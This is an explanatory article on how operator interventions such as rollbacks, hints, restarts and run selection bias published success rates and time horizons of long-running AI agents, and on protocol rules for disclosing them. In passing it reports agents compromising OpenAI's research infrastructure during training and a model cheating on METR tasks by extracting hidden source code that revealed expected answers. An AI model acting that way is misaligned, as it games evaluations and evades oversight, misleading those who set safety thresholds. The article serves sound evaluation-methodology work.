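# Disclosing operator interventions and rollbacks in long-horizon AI agent evaluations

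## What operators do during long agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, calling a tool, reading the result and then calling another. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and scoring the outcome. Many of these tasks now take hours or days, and a few take weeks. Operators seldom leave an agent alone for that long. Their interventions include pausing the agent, resuming it after a crash, returning it to a saved state, sending it a hint and raising its spending limit. A score reached with such help measures something different from a score the agent reached alone, and readers can tell which kind was published only if the people who ran the evaluation disclose what they did.

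### A run with a rollback in it

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a case that includes most of what operators do during a long run. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, was working on Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. It had to repair faults in the code that handles FITS files, a common format for astronomical images, and then build a catalogue of a set of images. Six files in the set were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged so that the repaired library would still reject them.

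The harness is the software that sits between the model and the files. It includes the prompts, tools, memory, retry logic, and limits on time and tokens (the word fragments providers use to meter a model's input and output). The harness here was mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a shell for typing commands. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to final score. The transcript is the step-by-step record of what the agent saw, wrote and did during the run.

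The agent repaired the library and then started the catalogue program in the wrong mode. The program overwrote the six malformed files with valid images. The run now met the first eight of the task's ten requirements, and the original files were gone from the disk.

The six files were still in the checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can continue. In Zhuang and colleagues' setup, it contains the agent's context (the messages the model reads before its next step) and the state of the environment (here, the files in the working directory). A rollback returns the run to an earlier checkpoint and discards what came after it. This run returned to the checkpoint just before the catalogue step. The six files came back, the library repairs stayed, and the failed attempt disappeared from the context except for a short note on what the wrong setting had done. On the second try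 the agent used the right setting, passed all 34 tests and met all ten requirements. In a parallel run without rollback, the same model tried to recreate the malformed files by hand, got their contents wrong, and met nine of the ten requirements.

A rollback does not undo everything an agent has done. The AgentRewind software restores ordinary task files, deletes caches, and leaves version-control history and files containing secrets unchanged. It cannot undo network requests or changes the agent made in outside services.

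In the Astropy run, the agent ordered the rollback itself, through a tool in its harness. If a person watching the screen had ordered it, the files and the final score of ten out of ten could have been the same, but the score would have been the joint result of the agent and a supervisor who spotted the fatal step. That person would have been an operator, which is any person, or any tool acting on a person's orders, that can affect a run from outside it. The rollback would have been an intervention, which is an operator's act that changes a run, its environment, its harness or its limits after the run has started.

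### Why long runs attract interventions

Zhuang and colleagues point out that even a low chance of error at each step adds up over a long run, and the risk of equipment faults adds up in the same way. Suppose each hour carries an independent 1% chance of a fault that halts the run. A half-hour run will almost always finish without one. The probability of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%, for a 24-hour run and 1 − 0.99^336, or about 97%, for a two-week run. An operator who never intervenes will therefore have very few finished two-week runs to report.

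Some problems are clearly infrastructure failures, which are faults in the evaluation equipment that stop a run from giving a valid measurement of the agent. For example, a server reboots, a disk fills up, or an access key expires in the twelfth hour and every later request from the agent is refused. Blocked processes are harder to classify. If an agent starts a program that waits for someone to type an answer and nobody does, the run hangs. The agent chose a bad command, but a harness with a time limit on commands would have returned control to it.

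Operators also have reason to intervene when an agent gets stuck in a loop, where it may submit the same failing work repeatedly, especially if the run is expensive. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use inside OpenAI used $23,000 of agent time a day in October 2026, at list prices. Cost can also make a spoiled run too expensive to repeat. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent system for about two weeks on an open question in catalysis, the behaviour of copper–zinc surfaces, using roughly 970 hours of GPU time. They report one run, and say that running rival systems on the same problem would have exceeded their compute budget. A team with only one run to report will repair a fault during the run if it can, rather than start again.

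Operators sometimes stop runs for safety, and the reason may lie outside the run. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) gives an example from training. On July 20, the company shut down the service that hosted its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. An evaluation interrupted this way would resume in a different environment from the one it started in.

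### Kinds of intervention

An operator can change a result in at least eleven ways.

| Intervention | Gives the agent information? | Removes a mistake? | Adds resources? | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hardly any | No | Only if background jobs continue while the clock stands still | Rule (maintenance) or someone who has seen the run |
| Restart from the beginning | Only if notes carry over | Yes, all mistakes so far | Yes, a fresh attempt | Rule (every crash) or someone who has seen a bad start |
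| Restore after a crash | Hardly any | Only those made since the checkpoint | Replaces lost time | Usually a rule |
| Rollback after a mistake | Only if a note or message comes with it | Yes | Yes, another try at the same step | Someone who has seen the mistake |
| Message to the agent | Yes | Indirectly, by pointing to it | No | Usually someone who has seen the run; a rule for stock reminders |
| Edit to files or environment | Indirectly, if the agent notices | Yes, if the edit repairs the agent's work | Sometimes, such as a missing package | Usually someone who has seen the run |
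| Harness change | Often, through new prompts or tool descriptions | Sometimes, through better error handling | Often, such as a new tool or more memory | Either |
| Extra time or budget | Only if the agent learns of it | No | Yes | Rule (repaying an outage) or someone who has seen the run |
| Early stop | No | No, but it can forestall one | Takes them away | Rule (a failure limit) or someone who has seen the run |
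| Score override | No | From the score only | No | Someone who has seen the result |
| Choice among finished runs | No | Yes, whole failed runs drop out | Yes, in effect: more attempts | Rule, if the operator fixed it beforehand; otherwise someone who has seen the results |

Score overrides and choices among finished runs happen after the agent has stopped. They change what the public learns about the run without changing the run itself. For a reader of the final score, the effect is the same as if the run had been changed.

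What triggers an intervention matters as much as the intervention itself. For example, an operator might give a run two extra hours. If operators follow a rule, written in advance, that restores exactly the time lost to a server outage, promising and hopeless runs alike receive it. If an operator grants the time after seeing that only one test still fails, only promising runs receive it, and the success rate rises for a reason that has little to do with the agent. Similarly, stopping a run early when the work happens to be correct removes the chance that the agent's next step would break it.

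An agent that returns to an earlier state with no memory of what went wrong may make the same mistake again. Zhuang and colleagues tested this by switching off parts of their software. On their 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time with no rollback available and 87.8% with the full version. When a rollback restored the files and the context but gave the agent no note about what had gone wrong, success fell to 51.2%, lower than with no rollback at all. When the agent got the note but the damaged files were not restored, success was 43.9%. The agents in this experiment chose when to roll back, and a person might choose better moments, so the figures may not hold for rollbacks that operators order. They do suggest that a disclosure should state whether the agent learned why it was rolled back, as well as that a rollback occurred.

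### Two intervention logs

Zhuang and colleagues logged four manual interventions during their formal runs. In all four, the agent had launched a program that waited for keyboard input, such as a bare interactive interpreter or a request to confirm a database migration. The harness had no time limit on shell commands, so the program would have waited forever. An operator killed the blocked process and did nothing else. The team then marked the task as "not clean" for the strategy under test and reran it from the start before computing any averages. They state that no intervention changed an agent's decision, the state of a task or a verdict.

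This is careful practice, and four entries are very few when the main comparison alone comprised 1,968 runs. Re-running was right because killing the process had handed control back to the agent, but the statement needs a small qualification, since a re-run is a new attempt that may end differently. The team ran each combination of task, strategy and model three times, and in about a quarter of the combinations the three runs did not all get the same verdict. Even so, if all four entries had fallen on a single strategy and model, which had 246 runs, they could have changed its success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points.

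The number of interventions a team has to log also depends on what it sets up beforehand. In this episode, if the team had set a ten-minute limit on shell commands before the first run, the harness would have killed the same four processes automatically, and there would have been no intervention to log.

The log of Fei and colleagues is of another sort. Their system, MatHarness, carries a research project from the first idea to a finished manuscript, and they report 16 human interventions over 13,679 tool calls:

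- one initial specification of the problem
- three local corrections
- one constraint on method
- two acts of goal steering
- nine approvals or escalations at points where the project could fork

Fei and colleagues let people act on the project only by sending a guidance message or by approving or rejecting a proposal. They barred people from editing files or steering the agent off the record, so the log should be complete by design.

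The initial specification came before the run, so it was not an intervention by the definition above, which leaves fifteen interventions. That count understates the effect of the three local corrections and the constraint on method, because each began as a message and became a lasting change to the harness. The team turned each of these four fixes into a reusable "skill", a set of instructions that agents in the system could call on from then on, and reports that none of the four problems recurred.

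Fork approvals look like the lightest form of help because the operator only answers yes or no. The system is designed to stop at critical points and present a summary, so the operator answers having just read how the project is going. One of the nine approvals gave computing time to a new series of calculations on formate, a molecule that sticks to the catalyst's surface. The draft manuscript's central claim was that the geometry of the surface reverses formate's effect. The new calculations overturned that claim by showing that how densely formate covered the surface also mattered, which the original comparison had not held constant. An auditing agent inside the system had spotted the flaw and called for the calculations, so the scientific credit is largely the system's. But a human decision was still one of the steps that led to the correct result, and a count of sixteen gives it no more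 weight than any other entry.

### Recovery that the agent performs itself

Many apparent rescues in a transcript involve no operator. In the AgentRewind experiments, the model had two extra tools, one that listed up to 80 earlier checkpoints and one that committed a rollback to a chosen checkpoint along with a note. After each rejected submission, the harness prompted the agent to consider whether to repair or go back, and no person took part in the choice. The auditing agent in MatHarness, which can order a check, a new plan or the withdrawal of a claim, is also part of the system under test until it escalates a question to a human.

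One way to distinguish recovery from intervention is to ask whether the mechanism was in place before the run began, on the same terms for every run, and whether anyone outside decided to use it in this run. Retry logic in the harness counts as recovery by this test. A watchdog script that restarts a crashed machine from outside is an operator's tool, but it follows a fixed rule. A colleague who notices that the agent is stuck and types the same restart command is intervening, because they decided to act after seeing the run.

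Evaluation reports still need to describe self-recovery, because it changes what the score measures. The 87.8% in the AgentRewind experiments is the score of GPT-5.4 with a rollback tool, so comparing it with another model's result in a plain harness would reflect more than the difference between the models.

Even a well-kept log can leave it unclear whether a person or the agent fixed a problem. Fei and colleagues describe a calculation that resumed from a truncated checkpoint and looped silently on a GPU. They credit MatHarness with tracing the fault to a corrupted history file, restarting from an intact checkpoint and writing a permanent rule for resuming. But the paper's main text also lists "the resume fix" among the technical fixes that came out of human interventions. Both accounts may be true, if a person noticed the loop and the system then diagnosed it. Readers need to know who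 noticed the loop to judge whether such an agent can recover from a corrupted checkpoint on its own.

### How common help is

The broadest figures on human help come from OpenAI and cover everyday work inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. It also said that agents needed more steering as tasks grew more complex.

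The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task. Fortune (2026) reported the same finding as one about tasks that took *agents* four to eight hours, but an agent may finish a day's human work in far less time or spend all night on a short task. OpenAI judged success with a classifier that was itself an AI agent, and excluded tasks whose outcome it could not establish. If those tasks were more often failures than successes, the success rates came out too high. The intervention figure is also coarse, because "at least one" covers both a one-line nudge and an afternoon of joint debugging.

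Let *S* be the share of tasks that succeeded and *a* the share of those successes that involved an intervention. The share of tasks that succeeded without one is then *S*(1 − *a*). With *a* above one half, using the overall success rate in that band as a measure of autonomous work would overestimate it more than twofold.

On November 18, OpenAI published a second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which this time estimated unaided success directly. EconoTimes reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour band without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% in the four-to-eight-hour band, up from 13%. The bands are again based on estimated human effort. Because OpenAI had updated its method since the September post, these rates cannot be combined with that post's figure to calculate how many tasks succeeded with help.

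Unaided rates also varied with the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, they were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) inferred from the second figure that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". That does not follow, because the 75% includes every task that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in, and September's figure suggests that there are many such tasks.

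Other companies count human help differently. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's rates alongside one from Anthropic, whose model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the measure allows for help that OpenAI's unaided rate excludes.

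None of these figures comes from a controlled test, since OpenAI did not give its agents the same fixed list of tasks in March and October. Researchers chose what to delegate, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices could account for part of the rise, alongside better models. Researchers also chose when to step in. If one impatiently sends a hint after ten minutes, the task no longer counts as an unaided success, even if the agent would have finished it alone. Delegating only routine tasks, on the other hand, raises the rate of unaided success.

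## How undisclosed interventions bias capability claims

Readers tend to take a published success rate as an unaided success rate, which is the share of all planned runs that succeeded with no intervention that could have helped the agent. If operators helped and did not disclose it, the bias is the difference between the two rates. Simple probability gives the size of this bias for the most common interventions, given some assumptions about how agents fail.

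### Rollbacks

If a task has n steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each step right independently with probability s, it completes the task with probability s^n. With s = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 37%.

Now suppose an operator watches the run. When a step fails, the operator notices with probability d, returns the run to the checkpoint before that step and allows one more try. A step can now succeed at the first attempt, with probability s, or it can fail, be caught and succeed on the redo, with probability (1 − s)ds. The probability of getting past each step rises to

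s′ = s + (1 − s)ds

If the operator catches half of the failed steps, s′ is 0.99495 and the agent completes the task 60% of the time. If the operator catches all of them, s′ is 0.9999 and the agent completes the task 99% of the time.

The operator needs few rollbacks to achieve this. Catching every failure takes about one per run, and catching half takes about one every two runs. When the operator catches half, 61% of the successful runs contain no rollback, so a reader who checks two or three successful transcripts could easily find no sign of intervention.

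The formula assumes that an uncaught failure ruins the run, so a "failed step" means a mistake the agent would not have repaired by itself. It also assumes that the operator never rolls back a good step, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. This last assumption is the weakest, especially when the rollback gives the agent no information about what went wrong. If retries succeed only half the time, an operator who catches every failure raises the run's success rate to 61% rather than 99%.

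The bias compounds with task length. Dividing s′ by s gives 1 + (1 − s)d, so the assisted success rate exceeds the unaided one by a factor of (1 + (1 − s)d)^n. For an agent with s = 0.99:

| Steps in the task | Unaided | Operator catches half of failed steps | Operator catches all failed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 60% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 95% |

When the operator catches half of the failures, the gap between the assisted and unaided agents' success rates peaks at about 25 percentage points, near 137 steps, and then narrows because the assisted agent also starts to fail. The ratio between the two rates keeps growing, and at 500 steps the assisted agent succeeds twelve times as often as the unaided one.

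### Time horizons

A time horizon turns success rates into a length of task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, which ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

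p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which it succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

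In a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. METR labels values above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026, the same day that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that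 the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

To see what hidden repairs do to a horizon, assume that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. Success then declines like a radioactive sample. An agent with horizon H completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/H). If operators repair a fraction q of failures as they occur, the failure rate falls to (1 − q) of what it was, and the horizon becomes H/(1 − q). A repaired run can still fail later. (If operators instead turned half of all failed runs into successes outright, success would never fall below 50% at any length, and the horizon would be infinite.)

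METR's doubling times convert this into months of apparent progress. In the January revision, the longest horizon among released models doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days counting from 2023, and every 89 days counting from 2024. The number of doublings that hidden repairs add is log₂(1/(1 − q)). For an agent whose unaided horizon is 4 hours:

| Share of failures repaired | Reported horizon | Apparent progress, 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196.5-day doubling |
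|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 hours | 0.9 months | 1.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 8 hours | 2.9 months | 4.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 75% | 16 hours | 5.8 months | 8.6 months | 12.9 months |

If operators repaired the same share of failures for every model, all measured horizons would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would still be correct. If that share rose over time, progress would look faster than it is. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, and the share of repaired failures rises from zero to one half over one year. The published figures would then show four doublings instead of three, or one every three months. A rising share is plausible because longer runs attract more interventions.

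Other errors also affect individual horizons more than they affect the trend. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Repairing half of an agent's failures changes its horizon by about as much.

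### Is the failure rate constant?

The constant-rate assumption comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) showed that it explains the results of Kwa and colleagues on research-engineering tasks quite well. It would give each agent a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. Forethought's web version of the paper offers the rationale that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. This is the s^n model again, with human minutes in place of steps. It also fits an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

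Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, which used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for survival data. This distribution has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull did, so the Weibull is not established either.

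The bias could be larger if the failure rate falls as a task goes on. With a Weibull survival curve of shape k, repairing a fraction q of failures at every stage multiplies the horizon by (1 − q)^(−1/k). If q = 0.5, the factor is 2 for a constant failure rate (k = 1) but 3.2 for k = 0.6, so a 4-hour horizon becomes nearly 13 hours.

But k can also fall below 1 because tasks differ. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but high in some tasks and low in others. As length increases, the successes increasingly come from tasks with low rates, so the average rate appears to decline. Repairing half of the failures in every task then exactly doubles the horizon, whatever the mixture of rates. If some tasks are beyond the agent, redoing them will also fail, and the horizon will grow by a factor of less than 2.

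There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and succeeded at the rates METR's type of curve predicts. H/(1 − q) therefore seems a reasonable central estimate, though the true value could be higher or lower.

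Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. Slight help therefore greatly extends the horizon of an agent in this range, because its success rate barely falls as tasks get longer. They see no reason to assume that the pattern for tasks up to 30 hours will hold for longer ones, so the conversion into months is least certain for the longest runs.

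### Choosing among runs

An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs fails three independent runs with probability 0.7^3, or 34%. If an operator runs each task three times and publishes the best run, the success rate appears to be 66%. For m runs and a single-run success rate p, the apparent rate is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The operator must be able to recognise a success, which is easy when a test suite checks the result.

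Best-of-three selection can raise a 30% average success rate over many tasks to at most 66%, and the real gain may be much smaller. Suppose the agent always solves 20% of the tasks, never solves 60%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its single-run rate is 30%. Best-of-three selection helps only with the last group and raises the total to 37.5%. In METR's data, most sets of runs either all succeeded or all failed, so the result of selection on a large benchmark would be closer to 37.5% than to 66%.

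A showcase of one difficult task is more vulnerable to selective reporting, because a developer will pick a task that the agent sometimes solves. An agent that solves the task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the developer publishes only the successful transcript, readers cannot tell this agent from one that solves the task every time.

### Dropping runs

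An agent that succeeds in 8 of 20 runs has a success rate of 40%. If the operators relabel four of the twelve failures as infrastructure failures and exclude them, the rate rises to 8 out of 16, or 50%, even though the transcripts are the same.

Excluding runs with real faults does not bias the success rate if the faults occur at random. If the expected rate is 40%, excluding four such runs would remove, on average, 1.6 that were going to succeed and 2.4 that were going to fail, which leaves the expected rate unchanged. The bias comes from looking for faults only in failed runs. Operators usually keep a run that passed despite a brief server outage, but have a reason to exclude one that failed after the same outage.

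Excluding only runs that had a real equipment fault can still bias the result when failing runs last longer than successful ones. Suppose that successful runs take 10 hours and failing runs continue without progress for 40. If each hour carries a 1% chance of an equipment fault that ends the run, 90% of the would-be successes finish but only 67% of the would-be failures do. An agent with a true success rate of 40% then scores 47% among the finished runs. The bias grows with the length of the runs.

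Exclusions are common enough that even careful researchers mention them only in passing. Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that their figure of eight runs per task is approximate because a small number of runs failed from infrastructure problems. On its time horizons page, METR says that an evaluation of about 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but that in practice the team often has to restart because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing.

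METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far such a decision can move a horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
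|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

No operator intervened in the runs where the agent cheated, but excluding them affects the estimate in the same way as excluding runs with interventions. Discarding them multiplied the estimate by more than six, equivalent to 11 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. If it had published only the middle one without an explanation, readers could not have guessed the other two.

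### Stopping or extending a run

An operator who can see how a run is going can change its score by choosing when to end it. Suppose an agent is working on a program that starts out broken. Each hour, the agent has a 10% chance of fixing the program if it is broken and a 10% chance of breaking it if it works. After ten hours, the program works in 45% of runs. If the operator instead stops each run as soon as the tests pass, the program works in 65% of runs (1 − 0.9^10). The agent is equally able in both cases, but in the second the operator decided when to submit, which was part of the task.

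Scores on a continuous scale have a similar problem, because the best value so far includes lucky measurements. For a note on measuring agents by what they achieve for a given expenditure, METR ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents' best times improved steadily. When METR measured the resulting programs again, the gains shrank, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. An operator who stops a run at its best reading and reports it will overstate the result in the same way.

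Extending the time limit raises scores in a different way. Suppose 8 of 20 runs pass within ten hours, and the operator grants two more hours to the four runs closest to passing. If three of them pass, the success rate rises from 40% to 55%. That may be a fair estimate of what the agent can do in twelve hours, since the other unfinished runs would probably have gained little from the extra time. But it is wrong as a ten-hour result, and comparing it with another model's ten-hour result would be misleading. METR acknowledges that its time horizon does not fully specify how much an agent may spend, and considers this more important when an agent is still making progress after spending about as much as the human labour would cost.

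Operators may also abandon runs that look hopeless. If they count these runs as failures, the score is slightly too low, because a few would have recovered. If they exclude them, the score is too high, for the reason given above for dropped runs.

### Interventions that lower the score

Interventions can also hurt an agent's performance. An agent that resumes after a pause may have lost part of its context or the connection to a background job. As with rollbacks, the effect compounds over a long run. Suppose operators pause a two-week run every night for maintenance, and each pause has a 3% chance of destroying something the agent needs. The chance of getting through all fourteen pauses without such a loss is 0.97^14, or about 65%. An agent that would otherwise succeed 50% of the time then succeeds about 33% of the time.

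Hints can work in both directions. Let p be the unaided success rate, g the chance that a hint rescues a run that would have failed, and b the chance that it derails a run that would have succeeded. The success rate with hints is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)g

Suppose a moderately good adviser rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed (g = 0.3) and spoils 5% of the runs that would have succeeded (b = 0.05). With this adviser's hints, an agent with an unaided success rate of 30% rises to 49.5%, while an agent with an unaided rate of 90% falls to 88.5% because it has few failures to rescue and many successes to spoil. The same operator, giving hints to both agents in good faith, has shrunk the gap between them from 60 percentage points to 39.

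### Comparisons and safety thresholds

A comparison between models is unsafe if teams help their agents by different amounts, even if each team helps only a little. Take two agents on the 100-step task, one with s = 0.99 and the other with s = 0.985. Unaided, they succeed 37% and 22% of the time. If the second agent's operators catch half of its failed steps and the first agent's operators never intervene, the second agent scores 47%, which reverses the ranking. Teams tend to treat agents unequally, since a developer is likely to watch its own new model more closely than the older model it uses as a baseline.

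Developers assign safeguards according to whether a model reaches a defined capability level. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below "High" in AI self-improvement. Undisclosed interventions can put a model on the wrong side of such a threshold. Suppose a company sets a threshold at a horizon of 8 hours, and agents fail at a constant rate. An agent with a true horizon of 6 hours will appear to cross the threshold if operators repair 30% of its failures, since 6/0.7 is about 8.6. The company then adds safeguards that its rule did not require. An agent with a true horizon of 10 hours will appear to fall short if badly handled pauses raise its failure rate by 30%, since 10/1.3 is about 7.7. This second error is more dangerous because the company omits safeguards that its rule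 required, and people checking for exaggerated claims would not look for it.

Evaluators combine several kinds of evidence, which limits how much any single score can bias their conclusions. Because METR did not trust its horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend when it judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. But sometimes a conclusion depends heavily on one long task. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this primarily on strong performance in one task, a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. A single unrecorded rollback could affect a conclusion like this, but it would barely change an average over 228 tasks.

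### Assisted performance

A developer might object that unaided success rates are artificial and that an evaluation that forbids help underestimates how useful the agent is. People who use agents at work send hints, restart crashed runs and undo mistakes, and OpenAI's figures suggest that help is common on long tasks.

Assisted performance is worth measuring, as the objection says. For some risks it is more relevant than unassisted performance, because a person who wants to misuse an agent will correct its mistakes. But it depends on both the agent and the helper. METR's note on expenditure accordingly plots performance against money spent separately for people, agents, and people assisted by agents. METR expects the third curve to lie above the other two if people use agents efficiently, but points to evidence that assisted people sometimes do worse than people working alone.

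An assisted success rate therefore means little until the reader knows who helped and how much. In the rollback example, the same agent scores 60% with a helper who catches half of the failed steps and 99% with one who catches them all. An evaluation team may well include someone who can catch them all, because its members wrote the task and can see the hidden tests. A customer's staff usually cannot catch every failed step, and someone who could do so in a long engineering job might be able to do much of the job alone. The 99% also depends on the helper's time. Catching every failure took only about one rollback per run, but someone had to check all 100 steps to know when to order it.

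## Setting the rules before a run starts

Operators can bias a result without meaning to if they decide how to treat each run after seeing how it is going. A team can make most of these decisions beforehand in a protocol, a plan for how it will run and analyse the evaluation. Clinical trials have relied on protocols for decades, and drug regulators have precise terms for departures from them.

### Deviations and amendments in clinical trials

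The terms come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies agree on common standards. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then publish ICH documents as guidance.

The FDA's *E3 Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (2013), a Q&A on reporting clinical trials, defines a protocol deviation as any departure from the protocol's design or procedures, whether accidental or deliberate, and even if it made no difference. A deviation is important if it might significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. The EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current international standard for conducting trials, defines an amendment as a documented change to the protocol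 itself.

Suppose a clinical trial admits patients up to age 65, and a doctor wants to enrol a 68-year-old. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, could amend the protocol to admit patients up to 70. Once the ethics committee approves the amendment, enrolling this patient follows the protocol. If the sponsor and the committee instead approve an exception for this one patient, the enrolment is a deviation despite their approval. The FDA's *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) applies the same reasoning to emergencies. Doctors may depart from the protocol before the committee approves the change if they need to remove an immediate danger to participants, but they should report it as a deviation.

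The FDA still listed the 2024 guidance as a draft in late August 2026, but the guidance's definitions of a deviation and an important deviation come from the 2013 document, which is final though not binding. FDA regulations do not define a protocol deviation, and Shah (2026) writes in *Protocol Deviations* that there has historically been little regulatory clarity about how to classify and manage deviations.

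### Which deviations are important

Whether a deviation is important depends on what it might have done, so nobody needs to prove that it changed the result. The FDA recommends that the protocol state in advance which types of deviation count as important, and allows sponsors to update the list as data accumulate.

For agent evaluations, a deviation is important if it could have changed whether a run succeeded, whether the run counted, or what the score measures. The person who classifies it should do so without looking at the outcome. A forbidden hint is an important deviation even if the agent ignored it. Most of the FDA's examples have close counterparts:

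| Important deviation in a clinical trial | Counterpart in an agent evaluation |
|---|---|
| Giving the wrong treatment or dose | Running the wrong model version, or allowing more tokens than planned |
| Giving an additional treatment that the protocol prohibits | Sending a hint or editing the agent's files when the protocol forbids it |
| Departing from the randomisation scheme | Choosing the next run by hand instead of following the planned order |
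| Revealing a participant's treatment too early | Showing hidden test results to an operator who can still intervene |
| Enrolling someone who fails a key entry criterion | Including a task whose solution is already in the agent's environment |
| Failing to collect data on the main outcome | Losing the final files, so that nobody can score the run |
| Failing to stop treatment when a participant meets the withdrawal criteria | Letting a run continue past its time limit |

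Starting a run an hour late is usually a minor deviation, like a clinic visit slightly outside its planned window. Some lapses are not deviations. The FDA gives the example of a missing staff signature on a hospital's log, which someone should fix but the protocol probably does not mention. Treating such lapses as deviations inflates the count and makes serious deviations harder to find.

Minor deviations can become important in large numbers, so the FDA asks sponsors to review them and reclassify them if necessary. For example, an unplanned pause every night for two weeks can noticeably lower the success rate, even if one pause seems minor.

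An operator can intervene in a run without deviating from the protocol. If the protocol allows operators to restore a run after a power cut, restoring it is an intervention but not a deviation. A permitted hint also follows the protocol, but the run can no longer count as an unaided success. Reporting no deviations therefore does not show that the agent worked alone. A deviation can also occur without an operator touching a run in progress, such as when tasks are run in the wrong order.

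### What an agent protocol must fix

The table gives example rules for an evaluation of one agent on four tasks, with a limit of 24 hours per run.

| Item | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Number and order of runs | Five runs of each task, 20 in all, in an order that a script generates and stores before the first run |
| Versions | One model snapshot with its provider and settings, and one revision of the harness |
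| Limits | 24 hours, 50 million tokens and ten minutes per shell command. The clock stops during an infrastructure failure |
| Permitted interventions | Restoring the latest checkpoint after an infrastructure failure. No messages, file edits or other rollbacks |
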